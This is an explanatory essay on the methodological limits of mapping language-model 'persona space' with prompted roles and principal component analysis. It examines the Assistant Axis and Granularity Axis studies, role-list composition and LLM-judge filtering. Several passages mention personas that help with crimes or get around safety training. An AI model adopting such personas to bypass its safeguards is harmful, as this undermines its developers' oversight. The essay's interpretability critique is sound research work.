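# Methodological limits of mapping persona space with prompted roles and principal components

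## How a persona-space study is carried out, and what the main one reported

Persona space is the set of directions in a language model's internal activity along which the characters it plays differ. To map it, researchers tell a model to play a long list of characters, record the numbers it computes while it answers in each role, and average those numbers into one point per character. They then use principal component analysis, a common statistical method, to find the directions along which the points vary most. The best-known study is *The Assistant Axis* by Lu and colleagues (January 2026), later accepted at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Lu's team mapped three models and reported that in each of them the direction of greatest variation measures how close a character is to the ordinary helpful assistant.

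Researchers are interested in persona space because of how developers build chat models. Pre-training produces a base model, which learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and so picks up the voices of many kinds of people and fictional characters. If given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since a text could continue that way. Post-training then turns it into an instruct model, which answers as an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes post-training as picking one character out of a huge cast and putting it centre stage. That character is the default assistant, the one a chat model shows when nobody assigns it a role.

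The model can still play other characters, and a user can often call one up with a one-line instruction. Some of these characters are harmless and some will help with a crime, so developers have a practical reason to study how the assistant relates to the others inside the model. Earlier work had mostly looked for one trait at a time, as Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Persona Vectors* for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Lu's team sampled hundreds of characters and studied how the model's representations of them were arranged. Other researchers now build on this procedure. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, reran its extraction steps in 31 languages, with a random sample of 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions.

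### Activations, layers and directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*, the model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron works on the current token's vector alone. Both parts update the same list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in the Lu study, has 64 such layers, and Llama 3.3 70B has 80.

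In persona-space studies, an activation is the state of that list at one layer for one token. It contains several thousand numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so an activation fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Distances, angles and averages work in that space as they do on paper, even though nobody can picture it.

Much of the research on model internals rests on the idea that directions in this space carry meaning. As Beckmann and Butlin explain it, the model encodes a token as a position along a vast number of these directions at once, and a researcher finds the position along any one of them by projecting the activation perpendicularly onto it. This position is the inner product of the activation with a unit vector in that direction. Researchers need to run the model and read its activations to do this, so persona-space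 studies use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top is the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their inner product is 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, it is 1, even though the second vector is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which stand at a right angle, it is 0, and for exact opposites it is −1. Intuitions from two dimensions mislead a little here. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random will usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03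 of zero, so a value such as 0.7 is a long way from coincidence. (Activations are far from random, so this is only a rough yardstick.)

### Principal component analysis

Suppose a researcher has $n$ role vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each of them the average activation for one character, and wants to know how the characters mainly differ. The first step is to compute the mean of all the vectors and subtract it from each:

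$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad \tilde v_i = v_i - \mu$$

Subtracting the average vector from each character's vector is called centring. It removes whatever all the characters have in common and leaves each character's difference from the average.

The second step is to form the covariance matrix:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde v_i\,\tilde v_i^{\top}$$

This is a square table with one row and one column for each of the dimensions. The entries on its diagonal give the variance of each coordinate, a measure of how widely the values scatter around their mean, and the other entries show how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of $S$ and put them in order of their eigenvalues:

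$$S u_k = \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \lambda_3 \ge \dots$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The vector $u_1$ is the first principal component (PC1), $u_2$ is the second (PC2), and so on.

In their review *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain why the components are eigenvectors of $S$. The variance of the points along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^{\top} S u$. This is largest when $u$ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue equals the variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, PC3 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to both, and so on. Dividing the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the total variance that lies along component $k$.

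A case with only two dimensions makes this easier to see. Pankavich and Swanson (2016), in *Principal Component Analysis*, work through the heights and weights of 30 young adults, in inches and pounds. The mean is 70.06 inches and 154.25 pounds. After centring, the covariance matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3.26 & 21.72 \\ 21.72 & 188.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 191.46 and 0.76. The first eigenvector is (0.11, 0.99) and the second is (−0.99, 0.11). The first component therefore accounts for 191.46 of the total variance of 192.22, or more than 99%. The data points for the 30 people lie very nearly on a line, along which taller people are also heavier. The line is nearly parallel to the weight axis, largely because weights in pounds cover a much wider range than heights in inches.

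One of the 30 people is 73.52 inches tall and weighs 176.49 pounds, which is 3.46 inches and 22.24 pounds above the mean. This person's position is 0.11 × 3.46 + 0.99 × 22.24, or about 22, along PC1 and about −1 along PC2. A researcher who kept only the PC1 position would lose very little information. The calculation is the same for role vectors, except that each point has thousands of coordinates instead of two.

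If $u_1$ solves the equation then so does $-u_1$, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima point out. Which end of PC1 counts as "high" therefore depends on the researcher or the software. The number of components to keep is also a matter of judgement. Many analysts keep enough to cover 70% of the total variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common "if subjective". In statistics, "loadings" are the individual entries of $u_k$, but in work on persona space, a character's loading on a component is the cosine similarity between its role vector and that component.

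The calculation returns directions and variances, and the researcher has to name the components. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 accounted for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine measurements contributed to it with the same sign, so they read it as overall size. PC2, which accounted for 16.7%, contrasted the three length measurements with the six of height and width, and they read it as an aspect of shape. A persona-space study works the same way, with characters in place of teeth and activations in place of measurements. The researcher looks at which characters lie at either end of a component and decides what those in each group have in common.

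### The procedure in the Lu study

Lu and colleagues first drafted 275 roles, each with a short description, by going back and forth with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Many are occupations, such as editor, analyst or engineer. Others are figures from folklore and fantasy (ghost, oracle, leviathan), and a few are hardly characters in the everyday sense (wind, virus, hive, ecosystem).

The researchers then prepared five system prompts for each role, following a template. A system prompt is text placed before a conversation that sets out how a chat model should behave throughout. Developers use system prompts to turn a general model into a customer-service agent, for example. One of the template's examples for the role of programmer tells the model that it has encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and technologies, and another asks for a programmer who enjoys debugging. The five prompts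 were meant to bring out different sides of the same role.

The model then answered the same 240 extraction questions under every system prompt for every role. With five prompts per role, this produced 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model across all 275 roles. The researchers also asked each model questions without assigning it a role, which gave them the activations of the default assistant.

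Models do not always follow the system prompt. Some refuse, and some answer as an AI with some traits of the role. A second language model therefore graded each response from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for fully playing the role. The researchers used these grades to decide which responses went into a role vector, and a single character could have two vectors, one from full performances and one from partial ones.

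For the responses that passed, they took the activation at every token the model had written, at a layer in the middle of the stack, and averaged. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, who borrowed the procedure to study deception and sycophancy, write the step as a formula. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the role vector for character $p$ is

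$$v_p = \frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{q \in Q_p} \bar h(p,q)$$

where $Q_p$ is the set of responses that count for that character and $\bar h(p,q)$ is the mean activation over the tokens of one response. The tokens of the system prompt and of the question stay out of the average. It is a drastic compression. If 1,000 responses survive the judge and each runs to 300 tokens, then 300,000 activations become a single point.

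Finally, Lu's team ran the component analysis described in the previous section on each model's role vectors separately. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where 27B means 27 billion parameters. The team chose them to cover several families and a range of sizes, within what it had the resources to run.

### What the study reported

The first result concerns how many directions it takes to describe the differences between characters.

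| Model | Components in total | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The totals exceed 275 because some characters have two vectors. The right-hand column caught readers' attention. Hundreds of characters, each a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, differ mostly along a handful of directions in Gemma and along fewer than twenty even in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin explain why this would be interesting if it holds: a single dimension could not capture the differences between characters, while a persona space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have no particular structure. The numbers fall between these extremes, much nearer the low end.

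The second result concerns the roles at each end of PC1. In Gemma, engineer, reviewer, planner, detective and evaluator load most strongly on one end, and bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith and bard on the other. The lists for Qwen and Llama are similar, with professional, analytical and helpful roles at one end and fantastical or unruly ones at the other.

Lu's team then measured how far the default assistant lies from the nearer end of the range on each component, on a scale where 0 is the very edge and 0.50 is the exact middle. The distance is 0.03 on PC1, which accounts for more of the variance than any other component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the next nine. The assistant's extreme position on PC1 alone is the main reason for interpreting that component as closeness to the assistant, which is a stronger claim than calling it, for example, a scale from sober to fanciful.

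The third result is that roles have similar loadings on PC1 across models. Researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare a direction in Gemma with one in Llama, because the models have separate activation spaces, and the hundredth number in one doesn't correspond to the hundredth number in the other. But the models share the same list of roles, so the researchers correlated the roles' PC1 loadings in one model with those in another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the loadings in one model rise in exact proportion to those in the other. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

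The components after the first were less similar across models. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, PC2 in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager, while in Gemma it seems to separate informal characters from systematic ones.

Lu and colleagues also defined a second direction without using principal component analysis. They subtracted the mean of the role vectors for fully played roles from the default assistant's average activation. A difference between two group averages is called a contrast vector, and this one is the Assistant Axis in the strict sense. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models, so the two directions are close but not identical. In the January abstract, however, "Assistant Axis" refers to the leading component itself, and Beckmann and Butlin also use the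 name that way. Lu's team recommend the contrast vector for practical work because PC1 might mean something else in another model. They mainly used the contrast vector for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes, and found that this changed how readily the models took on other identities.

The abstract on the ICML page describes an Assistant Axis in the models' activation space but omits the January abstract's statement that the axis is the leading component of persona space. That statement is nonetheless what made the study well known, and it is meant to apply beyond the three models studied. Anthropic interprets the presence of the same structure in all three as a sign of "something generalizable" about how language models organise their characters.

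That may be right, but the researchers also used the same 275 roles, system prompts, 240 questions and grading scale for all three models, and averaged and analysed all the activations in the same way. Jolliffe and Cadima write that principal components are "defined by the dataset at hand, not a priori", and in a persona-space study the researchers produce the dataset themselves. The leading axis may therefore describe the models, the design of the study, or both.

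## How the choice of roles decides which axis comes first

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so the ranking depends on which points are in the sample. In a persona-space study, the points are characters that the researchers choose. Lu's team aimed for breadth but describe no quotas for the different kinds of character. If their list had contained fewer ghosts and more accountants, PC1 might have pointed in a different direction, even though the model would have represented each remaining character in the same way.

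Readers have taken the ranking as a fact about language models. Beckmann and Butlin, for example, write in the caption to a plot of the 275 roles that the assistant axis is what mainly structures persona space.

### How the mix of characters sets the variance

Take an attribute with two values, such as fantastical or professional. A fraction $p$ of the roles are fantastical, and the average activations of the two groups lie a distance $D$ apart. Put the professional roles at 0 and the fantastical ones at $D$, on the line that joins the two averages. The mean position is then $pD$, and the variance is

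$$p(D-pD)^2+(1-p)(0-pD)^2=p(1-p)D^2$$

Roles within each group also differ from one another, but if the two groups are about equally spread out, this adds the same amount of variance whatever the mix. The distance $D$ depends on the model, given the prompts, while whoever wrote the list determines the fraction $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the list divides half and half, and it shrinks towards zero as either group becomes rare.

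Suppose the fantastical and professional roles are a distance $D$ = 10 apart. If the list has equal numbers of each, this attribute contributes a variance of 0.25 × 100, or 25. If only 5% of the roles are fantastical, it contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 100, or 4.75. Suppose the roles in both lists also divide evenly into solitary and sociable characters, and that these groups are 6 apart. That attribute contributes 0.25 × 36, or 9. The solitary-sociable attribute therefore ranks second in the balanced list and first in the list with few fantastical roles, even though the model separates fantastical from professional roles by the same distance in both.

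The leading axis changes at $p$ = 0.1, where 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. In a list of 275 roles, the leading axis is fantastical versus professional if at least 28 are fantastical characters, and solitary versus sociable with 27.

The example assumes that the two attributes are uncorrelated across the list and that their directions are perpendicular. Real lists don't fit these assumptions so neatly. If the fantastical characters also tend to be solitary, PC1 will blend the two attributes. With variances of 25 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, PC1 tilts about 22 degrees from the first attribute towards the second. This correlation also depends on which roles were chosen, such as including a wraith but leaving out sociable goblins.

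A related problem in statistics is range restriction, in which a sample covers only part of an attribute's range, so the attribute varies less in the sample than outside it. University admissions are the textbook example. Students admitted because of their test scores have similar scores, so the scores predict little among them. For an attribute spread evenly over a range of length $L$, the variance is $L^2/12$, so halving the range leaves a quarter of the variance. A list with no fantastical characters has $p$ = 0, and the analysis will then find no fantastical axis, however differently the model represents ghosts and accountants.

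Population geneticists encountered this problem earlier. They apply principal component analysis to people's DNA, and the resulting plots often look like maps of where the people come from. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, simulated a grid of populations that exchange migrants with their neighbours. With the same migration history, the plot reproduced the grid when the samples were equal in size and distorted it when they were unequal. Geneticists can at least sample from a real population, but there is no equivalent population of characters.

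### A list that runs from individuals to nations

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, came close to running an experiment on the role list, though their aim was to study social simulation, in which researchers have a model speak for many members of a society. If the model reasons on the same scale when it plays a worried parent as when it plays a central bank governor, the simulation contains fewer perspectives than it appears to. So they wanted to know whether models internally represent this difference in scale, which they call granularity.

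They wrote 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Individual | worried parent, grieving widow, small farmer |
| 2. Group or community | community organizer, youth sports coach |
| 3. Organisation | hospital administrator, museum director |
| 4. Institution | central bank governor, education minister |
| 5. Nation or above | head of state, World Bank president |

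All of the roles are human and none is fantastical. The rest of the procedure follows Lu and colleagues, with five system prompts per role and the same 240 extraction questions. It produced 90,000 responses per model, plus 1,200 from the default assistant. The main tests used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both at layer 18.

The Granularity Axis is a contrast vector, calculated as the mean of the role vectors at levels 4 and 5 minus the mean at levels 1 and 2. The team also ran principal component analysis on the 75 role vectors, without using the level labels, and compared PC1 with the contrast vector. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.972, and PC1 accounted for 52.6% of the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.960 and 42.5%. In both models, then, these roles differ mainly in social scale.

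The average position on the axis rises with each level. In Qwen3-8B, the averages are 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. Level 3 falls in the middle even though the team left it out of the contrast, and the top two levels have nearly the same average.

Several checks support the result. Five raters who saw only the role descriptions agreed closely with one another and gave 88% of the roles the same level as the original list did. With their labels, the cosine in Qwen3-8B rose slightly, to 0.983. The ordering also held when the model read identical text in every role. Results were more mixed in a permutation test, in which the team shuffled the level labels 20,000 times and rebuilt the contrast vector after each shuffle. In Qwen3-8B, only about 0.1% of the shuffles produced a vector as close to PC1 as the real one, but about 13% produced an equally strong rank correlation between levels and positions.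 Building an axis from labels already pushes the roles towards the order of those labels, so the alignment with PC1 is better evidence than the rank correlation.

This axis doesn't measure closeness to the assistant, but "social scale" may also be too simple a name for it. Most of the individuals on the list are in trouble (one is facing eviction, another has just had a frightening diagnosis), while the people at the top hold formal titles. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that scale goes together with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and time horizon.

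The cosine similarity between the Granularity Axis and the Assistant Axis was 0.225 in Qwen3-8B and 0.349 in Llama 3.1 8B. These values are well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the axes are still about 77 and 70 degrees apart. When the team removed the Assistant Axis from the data, what remained of the Granularity Axis still had a cosine similarity with PC1 of 0.940 in Qwen and 0.896 in Llama.

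The other is the position of the default assistant. In Qwen3-8B it is at 18.3, close to the average for the hospital administrator or museum director. In Llama 3.1 8B it is at 2.59, between the averages for level 3 (2.14) and level 4 (3.21). The team assigns it to level 4, although it is nearer to level 3. Either way, it is well inside the range. A researcher who started with these 75 roles would not have seen the extreme position that, in the Lu study, suggested PC1 measures closeness to the assistant.

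The list also shows range restriction. The five level averages in Qwen3-8B have a variance of about 71. If the team had started at level 3 and written only about directors, ministers and heads of state, the three remaining averages would have had a variance of about 7, a tenth as much, and an attribute other than social scale might well have come first.

### The same model with two leading axes

Differences between models could explain some of this, since Lu's team didn't use the small 8B models. But Qin's team also ran Qwen3-32B, one of the three models in Lu's study. Both teams asked the same questions and used layers at a comparable depth, the middle layer for Lu's team and layer 32 of 64 for Qin's.

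In the Lu study, PC1 in Qwen3-32B has bohemian, wanderer and trickster at one end and evaluator, examiner and reviewer at the other. In the Qin study, PC1 in the same model has a cosine similarity of 0.981 with the Granularity Axis and accounts for 46.0% of the variance. The default assistant is at the 44th percentile of the roles. Since the two studies found different leading axes in the same model, the leading axis of persona space is not a property of the model alone.

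The role list is the obvious suspect, but other things differed as well:

- **System prompts.** A language model wrote five separate prompts for each role in the Lu study. Qin's team filled five fixed templates with the name and description of each role, and three of the templates also state the role's level outright. Many of the descriptions spell out the scale as well. The one for the leader of a neighbourhood association, for instance, mentions thinking about a few hundred households.
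- **Filtering.** For Qwen3-32B, Qin's team skipped the grading filter that Lu's team applied and used all 1,200 responses for each role with equal weight.
- **Number of points.** The Lu analysis of this model had 463 role vectors and the Qin analysis had 75.

Qin's team varied some of these choices in the 8B models. The levels stayed in order when each of the five templates was used alone, including the two that don't name the level. Restricting the Qwen3-8B data to responses with the top grade for role-playing raised the rank correlation from 0.947 to 0.956. So neither the filter nor the explicit mention of levels seems likely to explain the whole difference. The descriptions are harder to rule out because they appear in all five templates.

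The most likely explanation is that the characters and their descriptions made most of the difference, but an experiment would be better evidence than my reading of the numbers. It could run the 75 roles through prompts of the kind that Lu's team used, then pool the two lists in different proportions to see which axis comes first in each mix. Neither team reports having done this. Qin and colleagues estimate that generating the responses and extracting the activations for their main analyses took 20 to 30 hours on a graphics processor, so computing time should not be a barrier, at least for the small models.

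The two studies may also have found some of the same structure in a different order. The collective-to-individual PC2 that Lu's team found in Qwen could be related to social scale, and could have ranked lower because the role list contained few institutions. It could also be a different axis, since a hive and a central bank governor are collective in different senses. Qin and colleagues compared their axis with the Assistant Axis but report no comparison with this component.

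### Six personas that are all assistants

A much smaller persona set produced a third leading axis. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) mainly wanted a way to turn a persona up or down while the model writes. Their method trains a classifier to tell prompts with a persona from prompts without one, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats this until the classifier does no better than guessing. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace.

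In an appendix, they also ran principal component analysis on the average activations of their six personas in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They interpret PC1 as the behavioural constraint a persona imposes, PC2 as identity and PC3 as style. They suggest that the models probably have a global structure for personas that corresponds to these categories.

The design already included these categories, however. The six personas came in three pairs: two for style (using emoji, writing in capitals), two for identity (an Indian assistant, an assistant that answers only in Chinese) and two for behaviour (refusing to answer, being frustrated). Each of the three components corresponds to one pair. Six points can yield at most five components, which also left little room for an unexpected result.

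All six prompts also describe an assistant, such as a frustrated one or one that uses emoji, so distance from the assistant could hardly vary. Malik and ElSherief averaged over the input tokens, while Lu's team averaged over the response, and that difference alone could change the components. Malik and ElSherief's analysis is therefore weak evidence about how models organise characters in general, but it does show how easily the components can reproduce the categories used to build the list of prompts.

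Researchers can also exploit this dependence. Mahadik and Skapars filled their persona sets with deceptive or sycophantic characters and honest counterparts, and one of their methods scores a text by its position along the resulting PC1. This is sensible to try because their choice of characters gives PC1 a good chance of capturing the trait of interest.

### What the trait list adds

Lu and colleagues partly address this by repeating their procedure with 240 character traits in place of the roles. For each trait, they used five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. A judge scored every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait, and the team kept a trait if at least ten pairs of responses differed by 50 points or more. The trait vector is the average activation under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging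 ones.

The result resembled the one for roles. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama needed seven. PC1 had traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Its correlation was above 0.81 between every pair of models. Lu's team takes this as evidence that a persona's similarity to the assistant is salient to the model.

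The traits show a pattern similar to the PC1 for roles, even though they come from a list of adjectives, which contains no ghosts or monsters. This is some evidence that the PC1 for roles does not result only from including enough such characters in the list of roles.

The same study also lists the five traits most similar to the default assistant in each model, which provides another check on the interpretation of PC1 as an assistant axis. In Gemma, these are the same five traits found at the assistant-like end of PC1. In Llama, three of the five match (strategic, diplomatic and supportive). In Qwen, none do. The default assistant is closest to pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest and generous, while the traits at the assistant-like end of PC1 are calm, solemn, serious, methodical and conscientious. Top-five lists are a crude measure, because different traits, such as solemn and pensive,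 can still be compatible. Still, the lists are good evidence for the interpretation in Gemma, decent evidence in Llama and fairly weak evidence in Qwen.

The bigger weakness is that the second list is not independent of the first, because Claude Sonnet 4 helped to draft both. If it tends to supply sober, useful items and colourful, unruly ones in roughly equal numbers, it will do so for adjectives as well as characters, and $p(1-p)$ will be close to its maximum both times. I know of no evidence for this tendency, but a second list from the same source can't rule it out. A different set of traits gave a somewhat different first axis. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the first component of 385 trait directions separates precise and knowledgeable from vague and superficial, a contrast described there as intellectual refinement, and the second component is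 warmth. The first component has something in common with methodical versus flippant, but is hardly the same axis.

Which axis comes first depends on the model as well as the list of roles. Lu's team also examined Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, and found that PC1 did not clearly distinguish assistant-like roles there. The default assistant was not at either end of it. So the procedure does not put an assistant axis first in every model.

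### What the rank of an axis can and cannot tell us

A defender of the Assistant Axis could object that the choice of granularity roles predetermined the first axis. Qin and colleagues put equal numbers of roles at five levels of social scale, so social scale was bound to come first. Lu's team had no such attribute in mind and tried to cover a wide range of roles.

I think a list built around one attribute can't show that a broader list is lopsided. But a broad list also has more of some kinds of role than others, and nobody has shown that the proportions in the Lu list are the natural ones, or what "natural" would mean here. Lu and colleagues call their set of characters "likely incomplete" and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona. They take the small number of components that cover most of the variance as a sign that they have at least captured important dimensions.

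The number of components describes only the characters in the sample. The 75 roles in the Qin study include no fantastical or non-human characters, and a reader could not detect this omission from the variance figures. A single component covers about half of the variance in Qwen3-8B, which makes the persona space look simple, but that result applies only to the roles sampled.

The better defence is that an axis can be real without ranking first. In the formula above, $D$ measures how far apart two groups are in the model, and adding or removing characters of the same kinds leaves it roughly unchanged. Even if social scale dominates the sample, another direction may separate the default assistant from everyone else, and pushing activations along it may change the model's behaviour. The steering results in the Lu study, for example, do not require the contrast vector to coincide with PC1.

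Some later work needs only a contrast vector. *Many Are My Names* (2026) follows the general idea of the Assistant Axis to build a contrast between assistant and role-play activations. It uses this contrast purely as a measuring scale and explicitly does not treat it as the canonical or only direction for the assistant persona. A contrast vector still depends on the role list to some extent, because one end is an average over the roles. An average over ghosts, bards and engineers differs from an average over ministers and widows. But a shift in the average is a milder problem than a change in which attribute comes first.

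The claim about rank, that closeness to the assistant is the main way in which a model's characters differ, therefore needs the qualifier "among the characters on this list". How informative the claim is then depends on which characters the list includes.

### What a defensible list would need

Survey researchers draw their sample from a sampling frame, a list of people such as an electoral register, which lets readers judge who could have been included. Persona-space studies need something similar, but there is no register of characters, so researchers first have to say which population they mean. It could be the characters that users ask chatbots to play, the speakers in pre-training text, or the personas that people use to get around a model's safety training. These populations would probably give different leading axes, and each set of axes could be correct for its own purpose. For monitoring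 a deployed chatbot, the characters in real user requests seem the best choice, because the variance would then reflect how the chatbot is used.

Drawing the roles from an existing source by a fixed rule would be an improvement on writing them for the study. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took 1,000 personas from an existing collection and repeated its measurement on random subsets containing 80% of them. The larger number helps, and the subsets show how much the result depends on a few individual personas, but they don't show what a different collection would have given. If half of a list is fantastical, about half of a random subset will be too, so $p$ hardly changes.

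A real test has to change the proportions of roles on purpose. Researchers first need to label each role as human or not, real or fictional, individual or collective, and cheerful or miserable. The rating exercise in the Qin study is a good example to follow, since the raters worked independently, did not see the original labels and were told not to balance the categories. The researchers can then drop whole categories, or give some roles more weight than others, and rerun the component analysis on the activations they already have, without collecting new responses from the model.

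The team could then publish PC1 with the range of proportions over which it stays the same. In the worked example, fantastical versus professional is the first axis as long as fantastical characters make up between 10% and 90% of the list. A range that wide would give readers good reason to trust the ranking, but a range of 45% to 55% would not.

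## Assigning roles by system prompt and filtering the answers

To turn a character's name into a role vector, researchers have to get the model to play the character and then decide whether it did. Lu's team assigned the roles with system prompts and used a second language model to grade the answers. The grading is more suspect than the prompts, because it led to most of the characters in Gemma and Qwen being entered twice in the component analysis.

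### The prompts and the questions

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the system prompts from each role's name and description, and the prompts can add much more detail than the name alone. One prompt for the alien, reprinted by Yoo and colleagues, describes a visitor from a distant galaxy trying to understand human civilisation and customs. A prompt describing an alien intent on conquest would presumably have produced a different vector. Averaging over five prompts reduces this problem, but the same model wrote all five from the same description.

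The default assistant also had five system prompts. Four told the model to behave normally, with wording such as "You are a large language model" or "Respond as yourself", and the fifth was empty. The model answered all 240 questions under each prompt, so 960 of the 1,200 default responses came from prompts that explicitly told the model what to be. Such an instruction might make a model mention being an AI more often.

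This seems to matter little, at least for the contrast vector in Qwen 3 32B. Yoo and colleagues recorded the default with no system prompt and used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but their English axis still had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two runs of their own procedure had a similarity of 0.969, so their axis differed from the published one only slightly more than it differed between runs.

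The choice of questions is harder to dismiss. Lu's team wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Most of the 50 randomly sampled questions that Yoo's team printed ask for an opinion or advice, on topics such as small talk, unions and whether to drop out of college. None asks for code, a calculation, a translation or a summary. Several assume that the respondent has a personal past, such as the one about what advice the model would give to its younger self. A chat model with no assigned role may well respond to that question by explaining that it is an AI, while a model playing a hermit or a soldier answers it in character.

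The conversation experiments in *The Assistant Axis* suggest that the choice of extraction questions matters. A regression using only the text of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell on the axis. Technical questions, editing and requests for checklists kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away. If the extraction questions had been coding and editing tasks, the characters would probably have differed less from one another and from the assistant. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test on a few dozen roles.

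### What the grades measure

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It received the question and the response, and returned a single number.

| Grade | Response | What the team did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clearly refuses to answer | Discarded it |
| 1 | Says it cannot be the role, but offers help with related tasks | Discarded it |
| 2 | Identifies as an AI, but has some attributes of the role | Put it into a "somewhat" vector |
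| 3 | Plays the role fully, for instance without mentioning being an AI | Put it into a "fully" vector |

Grades 2 and 3 differ mainly in whether the model still says it is an AI, rather than in how well it plays the part. A model playing an altruist gets a 2 if it talks movingly about sacrifice but mentions being an AI. A model playing a consultant can get a 3 for the same answer the default assistant would have given, as long as it doesn't mention being an AI. For roles close to the assistant, the judge therefore can't easily distinguish a convincing performance from an answer that ignores the system prompt.

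In-character refusals are another weak point of the filter. A hermit might well tell a stranger to go away, and on a literal reading of the original scale that answer gets a 0. Lu's team may therefore have discarded some refusals that suited surly characters, though probably not many. Yoo and colleagues rewrote the scale so that a refusal in character gets a 3. Lu's team had a human check the judge they used for harmful answers, with 91.6% agreement on 200 samples, but they describe no such check for the judge that scored role-playing.

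### Characters that entered the analysis twice

Lu's team kept a vector for each combination of role and top grade (2 or 3) that had at least ten responses. The robot role could therefore have both a "fully robot" vector and a "somewhat robot" vector, which went into the component analysis as separate points.

The published totals reveal how often this must have happened. Let $d$ be the number of roles with two vectors, $s$ the number with one and $z$ the number with none, and let $N$ be the total number of vectors. Then

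$$d+s+z=275, \qquad 2d+s=N$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $d = N-275+z$. Since $z$ can't be negative, $d$ is at least $N-275$. It is also at most $N/2$, because each of these roles has two vectors.

| Model | Role vectors | Roles with two vectors: at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 173 | 224 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 188 | 231 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 102 | 188 |

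If a model plays the ghost fully in 1,190 of 1,200 responses and mentions being an AI in the other ten, those ten responses, less than 1% of the total, get their own vector, with the same weight in the analysis as the vector for the 1,190. The vector for the ten will also be noisier, and the questions behind it will probably be the ones that most often lead a model to talk about itself.

Results from Yoo's team give a rough idea of how lopsided the weighting is. In the eleven best-resourced languages other than English, 82.4% of Qwen 3 32B's responses got the top grade, so at most 17.6% could have got a 2. The team used 30 roles and the reworded scale, so the figure for the original data may differ. Yet at least 188 of the 463 Qwen vectors, or 41%, are "somewhat" vectors.

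The mix of characters in the role list caused the same kind of problem, and the same formula applies. Suppose saying "I am an AI" shifts a role's average activation by a distance $D$, in roughly the same direction for every role. If a share $p$ of the vectors are "somewhat" vectors, the attribute contributes a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$. In Qwen, at least 188 vectors are of each kind, so $p$ lies between 41% and 59%, and the factor $p(1-p)$ is at least 0.241, out of a maximum of 0.25. The factor is at least 0.237 for Gemma and 0.197 for Llama. The design thus gives this attribute close to the largest variance it could have for a given $D$.

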